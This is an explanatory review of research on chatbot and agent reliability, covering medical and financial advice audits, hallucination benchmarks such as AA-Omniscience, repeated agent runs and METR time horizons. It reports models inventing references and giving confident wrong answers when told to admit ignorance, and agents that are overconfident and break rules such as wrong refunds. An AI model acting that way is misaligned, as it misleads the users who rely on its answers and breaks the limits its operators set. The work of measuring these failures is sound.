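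*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that, in answers to questions about the skin condition rosacea, ChatGPT invented between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references and DeepSeek between 10.0% and 58.3%. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

Saturn, a British company that sells AI tools to financial advisers, tested 18 models on 121 questions about topics such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, asking each question five times. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that the 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time.

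An answer counted as wrong if it left out any figure, rule, warning or deadline on Saturn's list, and more than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance 2.3%, together about 5% of all answers. Omissions can still be costly, for example if someone misses a tax deadline. Saturn has an interest in showing that consumers can't rely on chatbots alone, because its customers are professional advisers.

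A missing condition can also make a statement false. In a 2025 test by the consumer group Which?, Copilot said that passengers were always entitled to a full refund if their flight was cancelled or delayed, but they are entitled to one only in some cases.

### A randomised trial of medical advice

Audits measure the quality of a chatbot's answers, but patients' outcomes depend on what they do after reading those answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. The scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking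 after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that fitted each one. The researchers assigned participants at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service site. Each group gave 600 responses.

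The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenarios and asked the questions directly. They did much worse with participants in between. The table shows how often each stage produced at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
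| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

The chatbots made no significant difference to how often participants chose the right level of care. Participants chose correctly in about 43% of cases overall, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Better conversations could have helped only a limited amount, because the models on their own were right 56.3% of the time.

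Communication failed at two points, the first being that some information never reached the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Doctors normally ask patients for missing details, because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

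An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In at least half of the conversations where a relevant condition came up, the participant left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, and participants had to choose among them. Their final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7% correct. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

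The models also made mistakes that participants could do little about. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

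Tests without real users did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. They also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios than people did. Tests of conversation that rely on simulated users, such as the split-instruction experiments of Laban and colleagues, may therefore not reflect how real users behave.

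Participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, so they may have been calmer or less careful than someone who is ill. The researchers connected the models to their own chat page, which left out the hidden instructions and other features of a commercial chatbot. All three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old. Newer ones would probably score higher on their own, but that would not necessarily help their users, since these three already named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time.

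### Estimating the error rate in ordinary use

As the results below show, an audit's headline figure depends heavily on what the auditors count as a failure, so it isn't simply the chance that a chatbot's next answer will be wrong.

| Audit | Broad measure of failure | Share of answers | Narrower measure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, news | Any significant problem | 45% | Major factual error | 20% |
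| Forum AI, elections | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Tiller and colleagues, health | Somewhat or highly problematic | 49.6% | Highly problematic | 19.6% |
| Saturn, personal finance | Any required item missing or wrong | 57% | Invented rule or outdated guidance | about 5% |

Even with an agreed definition, the error rate would depend on the questions asked. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of routine questions wrong and 50% of difficult ones. If one question in ten is difficult, its overall error rate is 9.5%. If half are difficult, it is 27.5%, and in an audit of only difficult questions, it would be 50%. Auditors tend to choose topics where mistakes are likely or harmful, which helps them find faults but leaves out the many easy requests people make, such as rewriting an email.

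Independent experts would need to check a random sample of real conversations to estimate the rate in ordinary use. The companies hold those conversations, which are private. Eloundou and colleagues had access to them at OpenAI but used them to study how users' names affected the chatbot's answers. Expert checking would also be slow, and a company could update its chatbot before the results came out.

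## Comparisons of models by size and release: factual questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether scaling and post-training help by putting the same questions to 32 models of different sizes, released between 2020 and 2023. The newer models got more questions right, but the researchers concluded that users could no longer tell which questions the models would get wrong.

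The set contained ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some were base models, which had only been pretrained, while others also had post-training such as fine-tuning or RLHF. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models came in both forms, with the same size and pretraining, so the researchers could separate the effect of post-training from the effect of size.

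The researchers asked the models to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions and do office tasks such as shortening the keynotes in a conference agenda. They worded each question in 15 natural ways, set the temperature to zero and collected about 4.2 million responses. A program marked each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, a category that included refusals, admissions of ignorance and any other output that did not amount to an answer.

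### How the 2024 study measured reliability

Difficulty concordance measures how well a model's errors match what people find hard. Volunteers judged the difficulty of sample questions, and the researchers used their judgements to place every question on a scale from 0 to 100. A model with perfect concordance would get everything right up to some point on the scale and everything wrong beyond it, so its users would know which questions to give it.

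Zhou and colleagues calculated what they call prudence, the share of answers that are either correct or avoidant, so declining a question counts the same as answering it correctly.

The last measure is prompting stability, the chance that a result stays the same when the wording changes:

stability = ½ × (chance of "right" again after "right" + chance of "not right" again after "not right").

Stability would be 1 if changing the wording of a question never affected whether the model got it right. It would be at its minimum of 0.5 if the model got every question right with half of the wordings and wrong with the other half, because the result for one wording would then not help predict the result for the next. The researchers rescaled this range to run from 0 to 100 and calculated a second version for prudent and incorrect answers.

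### More right answers and more wrong ones

Post-trained models were much less sensitive to the wording of a prompt than base models such as the original GPT-3, which could do some easy tasks only with a carefully chosen prompt. Some variation with wording remained at every level of difficulty.

Concordance did not improve. All the models did worse on harder questions, but they also got easy ones wrong, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

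Avoidance fell sharply after post-training and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Some of the questions that earlier models had avoided now got right answers, but many got wrong ones. Imagine two models that each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Later model | 45 | 50 | 5 |

The later model answers more than twice as many questions correctly, and its answers are slightly more trustworthy, since 47% of them are right compared with 40% for the earlier model. But it also gives 20 more wrong answers, which makes it worse for someone who would have looked elsewhere after a refusal. It is still better for someone who checks every answer.

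The models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, and these people often accepted wrong answers. Both the models and the human checkers made few mistakes only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify.

The paper's title is stronger than these results justify, because accuracy and stability, two of the things users want, both improved. The fall in avoidance also looks worse than it was, because the base models' avoidant responses were often text that nobody could read as an answer rather than cautious refusals. When post-trained models did avoid a question, they were more likely to respond with some form of "I don't know", although this was not consistent and did not make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

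The comparison of models by size is harder to dismiss. Zhou and colleagues calculated wrong answers as a share of all responses that were either wrong or avoided the question. This share is 38% for the earlier model in the table and 91% for the later one. In the real models, it rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training. Larger base models gave more right answers, but also more wrong answers in total.

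### Whether later models had the same faults

The study was out of date when it appeared. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023. He tried some of the paper's examples on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and found a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia said that anagrams, long sums and questions about distances between cities are unusually hard for language models, and that few people use them for these tasks.

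Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues replied with examples of failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Both o1 models sometimes spent more than 100 seconds on a very hard problem and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The researchers call these examples anecdotal. Haya had started from GPT-4's failures and found improvement, while the researchers had searched for failures in the new models. Both reports can therefore be true, but neither gives an error rate.

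There are similar doubts about inverse scaling, an older finding that larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Researchers collected such tasks in the early 2020s. Some contained an easy question that distracted the models from the harder one they were meant to answer, and others came with misleading examples. On some of these tasks, the trend later reversed with still larger models. A decline across a few model sizes therefore doesn't reliably predict how the next size will perform.

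### Separating knowledge from guessing

Since November 2025, the public test *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has tracked almost the same ratio as Zhou and colleagues' share of wrong answers among non-correct responses. Its 6,000 questions were written with the help of GPT-5 from reference works and official documents in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. The models can't search the web, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so guessing goes against their instructions.

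Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu (a unit of heat) per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. From these marks the researchers calculate two main figures:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

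index = percentage correct − percentage wrong.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers incorrectly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The index covers all the questions and runs from −100 to 100. It deducts one point for each error, so guessing raises the expected score only when a model is more than 50% confident.

GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both got 39% of the questions right, but GPT-5 had a lower index because it gave more wrong answers. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all the questions. Its index was therefore 39 − 49, or about −10. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, so it was wrong on 39% of all the questions and its index was close to zero.

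Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question.

### Results from GPT-5 to Gemini 4

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the test's public leaderboard, shows that by April 2026 GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, with 57% and an index of 20. The model must therefore have answered 37% of the questions wrong, which is 86% of the 43% it did not get right. *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a compilation by the software vendor CodingFleet, gives the same 86%.

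GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5, but it declined to answer slightly less often when it didn't have the right answer. Its share of wrong answers still fell from 49% to 37%, because it lacked the right answer to fewer questions. With GPT-5's hallucination rate, it would have been wrong on about 35%. In the models Zhou and colleagues studied, by contrast, more right answers did not bring fewer wrong ones.

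The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. The last column gives the share of a model's answers that were wrong, ignoring partly correct ones. Most of the figures come from rounded percentages, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 58% |
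| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 63% | 43 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 24% |
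| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 7% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro got almost the same share of questions right, but 3.1 Pro gave just over half as many wrong answers. A model can therefore guess much less often without learning more facts or losing many right answers.

OpenAI's models changed in the same direction a few months later. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, with both models at their highest reasoning setting, the hallucination rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. If Sol got 58% right, it would have been wrong on about 39% of the questions and Astra on about 19%. Greater knowledge would account for only about four points of that difference, and less guessing for the rest.

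Claude Fable moved the other way. In August 2026, Fable 5 had an index of 43 with 65% of its answers correct, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. After Astra's release, a later copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave Fable 5.1 the same index with 67% correct. The new version knew slightly more and guessed more, and the two changes cancelled out. (Both results came from a setup with a fallback model, which may have affected them.)

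These results don't show a steady trend. In April 2026, one version of Grok 4.20 had a hallucination rate of 17%, while GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86%. The gap between these two models, both available that month, is larger than the improvement from Sol to Astra.

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower as a result, without having got worse. The hallucination rate should be less affected than the index, because it is calculated only from questions the model did not get right. Fable 5.1's rate was similar on both versions. However, its accuracy rose by a point, although removing easy questions should have lowered it, so other things may have changed as well.

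At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the leaderboard's index. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but it got more than four times as many questions wrong as Carbon did. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. With the three-point penalty discussed in the theory section, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

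Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three on the index, where Fable 5.1 was third with 46. Argon must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, because with half right it would have been wrong on 2% and scored 48.

### What changes between one release and the next

A new release usually differs from the last in size, training data and post-training at once, and companies often keep the details secret. A comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 can show that the result changed, but not which of these differences caused the change. The figures also come from different reasoning settings, "high" for GPT-5 and "xhigh" for GPT-5.5.

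Among downloadable models, whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones generally got more answers right but were not consistently less prone to hallucination. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better index than some larger models. Zhou and colleagues also found that increasing a model's size improves its knowledge more reliably than its caution, but the newer data don't show that it makes models guess more.

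The twin models in the 2024 study are better evidence about post-training because each pair shared the same pretraining. They show that the post-training used in 2022 and 2023 reduced avoidance, but not that post-training has to. The drop from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro suggests that it doesn't. Google could have changed more than the post-training between those versions, so experiments that train models to abstain are a more direct test.

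A small model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the first version of the test, at 1%. It probably knows few of the answers, since Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer. A low rate also doesn't mean that the answers a model does give are reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more questions than GPT-5 and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, which brought its rate to 26% against GPT-5's 81%, but both models were wrong more than half the time when they did answer.

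The choice of questions probably exaggerates progress. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on leading models of 2025 and used the results to make sure the test was hard enough. Those models therefore faced questions chosen partly because models like them had failed, a disadvantage later models did not have. Leaked answers are a smaller worry, because the company publishes a tenth of the questions and the 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1 scored almost the same on the public and private ones.

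None of these percentages is the chance of an error in daily use. Suppose GPT-5.5 knew the answers to 95 of a user's 100 questions and guessed on the other five at its usual rate of 86%. It would give about four wrong answers. The real number could be higher, because few users tell a chatbot to admit ignorance, or lower, because many chatbots can search the web. The 2025 results also varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best index in law and software, Grok 4 in health and science, and GPT-5.1 in business. All the questions are in English, so the test doesn't measure how the models do in languages where they know less.

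AA-Omniscience also asks each question only once. When Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, the index hardly changed. But the index is an average across 6,000 questions, so it can stay steady while individual answers switch between right and wrong, as in Hua and colleagues' rewording experiments.

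## Repeated runs of long tasks: whether dependability follows ability

An agent builds on its own earlier work, so a small error can do more damage than a wrong answer to a single question. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a task takes 100 steps, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, its chance of success follows the same formula as pass^k, with steps in place of attempts:

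0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

The table gives the result for other success rates and task lengths.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but a 100-step task would go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

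Real agents often break both conditions. Many can repair mistakes, for example by running a program's tests and fixing what fails. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one that makes an error in 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Some mistakes are harder to repair, such as a refund that has already been sent.

Errors also tend to cluster in certain tasks. If an agent makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and errs in 2% of steps on the rest, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of the tasks instead of 37%. But the error rate may also grow during a task, as when Camassa and Shiller's models drifted away from their instructions. If it climbed steadily from 1% to 3% over the 100 steps, only about 13% of attempts would succeed. The formula therefore can't predict how a real agent will do, and researchers have to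 run whole tasks repeatedly to find out.

### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent attempted every task five times.

The tasks came from two tests. GAIA supplied 165 questions that take several steps, such as browsing the web and reading files, and that people typically answer with over 90% accuracy. The other 26 came from the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. This part has 50 tasks, but the researchers left out 24 in which earlier work had found errors.

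They measured four dimensions of reliability, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Five runs with identical instructions |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Reworded instructions, technical faults and new data formats |
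| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | A confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences could be | GPT-4o read the record of each run |

GPT-4o also wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The format changes were equally ordinary, such as a departure time of "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

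For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds, 0.36 if 80% do, and 0 if half do. A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, since the outcome never changes. Models A and B from the first section, both 80% accurate, would score 1 and 0.36 respectively.

With only five runs, the measure makes agents look more consistent than they are. Five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. One with an 80% chance would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

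The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which left the rounding effects described in the theory section as the main source of variation between runs. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so the researchers ran them with their default settings.

### What improved and what barely did

Calibration improved noticeably. Early models often reported high confidence on tasks they then failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, was closer to their actual success rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, however, every agent was still badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved a little.

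Recent agents also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench.

The agents made much less progress in telling their successes from their failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by the probability that an agent assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which results to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed modest ability.

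On the Princeton University team's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agent with the highest accuracy, 80.0%, scored 0.54 on this measure. Its confidence would be of little help to a company deciding which cases to send to staff.

Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The most accurate agent scored 0.85, which means two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 9% of the time. An agent with 66.5% accuracy scored 0.69, and two of its runs differed about 19% of the time. The least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80, largely because it failed so often.

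The four agents with an accuracy above 74% all scored at least 0.81 for consistency. The rest scored between 0.55 and 0.73, apart from the least accurate agent. The best agents seem to be more consistent, although an agent that solves most tasks every time has fewer tasks left on which its results can vary. Rabanser and colleagues found, however, that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. On GAIA, the cost of a run varied widely.

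Agents were still sensitive to rewording, more so on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline's booking system allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On an open-ended question, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the results. The rewording score is accuracy on the reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, and it ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 on the dashboard. At a score of 0.84, an agent that solves 75% of the original tasks solves 63% of the reworded ones.

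Most agents scored close to 1 when the researchers injected technical faults into 20% of the agents' calls to their tools, but this test was gentler than that rate suggests. In the code printed in the paper, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see a fault in about 2% of calls. This may partly explain why, to the researchers' surprise, agents coped better with technical faults than with rewording.

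The paper's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The separate results for consistency and for telling successes from failures are better evidence of this than the dashboard's overall scores, where accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Those two scales aren't comparable. Overall reliability starts high and has little room to rise, because every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness and even a weak agent gets points for failing consistently.

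### Limits of the agent tests

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two tests cover a narrow part of what agents do, that another group could reasonably choose other measures, and that GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the rule violations. They also note that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. With only 26 tasks in τ-bench, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score.

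The researchers used only one scaffold for each test. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and it can greatly change the results. Princeton University's *HAL*, the group's wider leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a test called CORE-Bench with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with the group's previous one. Part of the gain came from corrections to the marking.

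The final version of the reliability study also fixed two problems in the preprint. The old formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. Some agents could find the answers to GAIA questions, either in a file stored with the task or in copies of the test online. After fixing both problems and adding newer models, the researchers still found small gains on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

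In November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is unclear whether the newest models have become more consistent.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If an agent makes the same mistake every time, its developer can find and fix the cause, but random mistakes are harder to trace. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, measured how much of a model's error was of each kind. They used a standard result from statistics:

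error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part, the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance is the part that differs from run to run. What the researchers call incoherence is the share of error due to variance:

incoherence = variance / error.

In this example, a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and error is the average squared distance from 1. Model B succeeds on each task with probability 0.8. Its error is 0.2, of which 0.04 comes from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. Model A has the same total error but always fails the same tasks, so its incoherence is zero.

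Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice exams, repairs to real software and questions about safety. Incoherence rose in every model and on every kind of task as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Incoherence rose sharply when a model spent longer on a problem than it typically did on that same problem, but fell slightly when the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning. One explanation is that a model reasons for longer in runs that have already gone wrong, so long reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause.

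On easy tasks, random error made up a smaller share of the total error in larger models. On hard tasks, that share stayed the same or rose with size, although larger models made fewer errors overall. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. As these models got larger, their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (random error).

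Combining several attempts reduced the random part, as voting does for Model B. This works for an exam question, but not for an action such as sending a refund, which an agent can't repeat and average.

A serious weakness of the measure is that incoherence can rise while a model becomes more dependable. With the scoring in the example above, a model's incoherence on a single task equals its success rate. If its success rate rises from 50% to 90%, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, yet the chance that two runs disagree falls from 50% to 18%. Hägele and colleagues make clear that they measure the type of error, not how often it happens, but a reader who takes "incoherence" to mean unreliability could draw the wrong conclusion.

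The measure also requires a known right answer, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it reveals little about open-ended goals. Their broader suggestion, that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, is therefore much less certain than the test results. Their finding on size is easier to believe because Rabanser and colleagues, using other tests and some newer models, also found that larger models were not reliably more consistent.

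### How task length affects success

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. The horizon was around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

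METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs an agent six times on each task. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%, so it measures how difficult the tasks are. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

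In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which are starting to be inadequate for measuring the strongest models.

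Most uses require success more than half the time. Under METR's original estimates, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. This gap is much wider than a simple model of failure predicts.

The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed such a model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is how radioactive atoms decay, and the 50% horizon plays the part of the half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

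S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 × h. Claude Opus 4.5 has an h of 289 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure of 27 minutes.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since concluded that his assumption was probably wrong, and that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. A standard way to allow for this is to add a second number, K, to the formula:

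S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^K).

This is the original model when K = 1, and the failure rate declines when K is below 1. A K of about 0.48 fits both of METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares the two versions.

| Length of task for a human | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 26% |

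Agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the constant-rate model predicts. This could happen even if agents don't become more careful as they work, because METR compares different tasks at different lengths. If an agent can do some tasks but not others, the ones it can't do lower its success rate even when they are short, while the long ones it can do keep its success rate on long tasks above the model's prediction.

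METR's results for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, suggest such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them, even though some take people longer than its 50% horizon.

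The 80% figure is uncertain because METR derives it from the same fitted curve as the 50% figure, so it depends heavily on how steep that curve is. The 27-minute estimate also predates the correction made in March. Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. With K at 0.48, the 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 2.5 seconds, but under the constant-rate model it would be about four minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

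METR has found very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, dependability follows ability with a delay. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes would need about 3.4 doublings to reach 4 hours 49 minutes, which would take roughly 15 months at 131 days per doubling.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and can be marked automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The experts METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced colleague could.

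### Long tasks with a person watching

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how agents perform in the company's own research. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

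An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. The company also doesn't say how many of these tasks would have succeeded without help. Some interventions may have rescued a failing run and others may only have sped it up, but a success rate that includes both overstates what the agents can do alone. For example, if agents succeeded at 80% of these tasks and half of the successes involved no intervention, the unaided success rate would be 40%.

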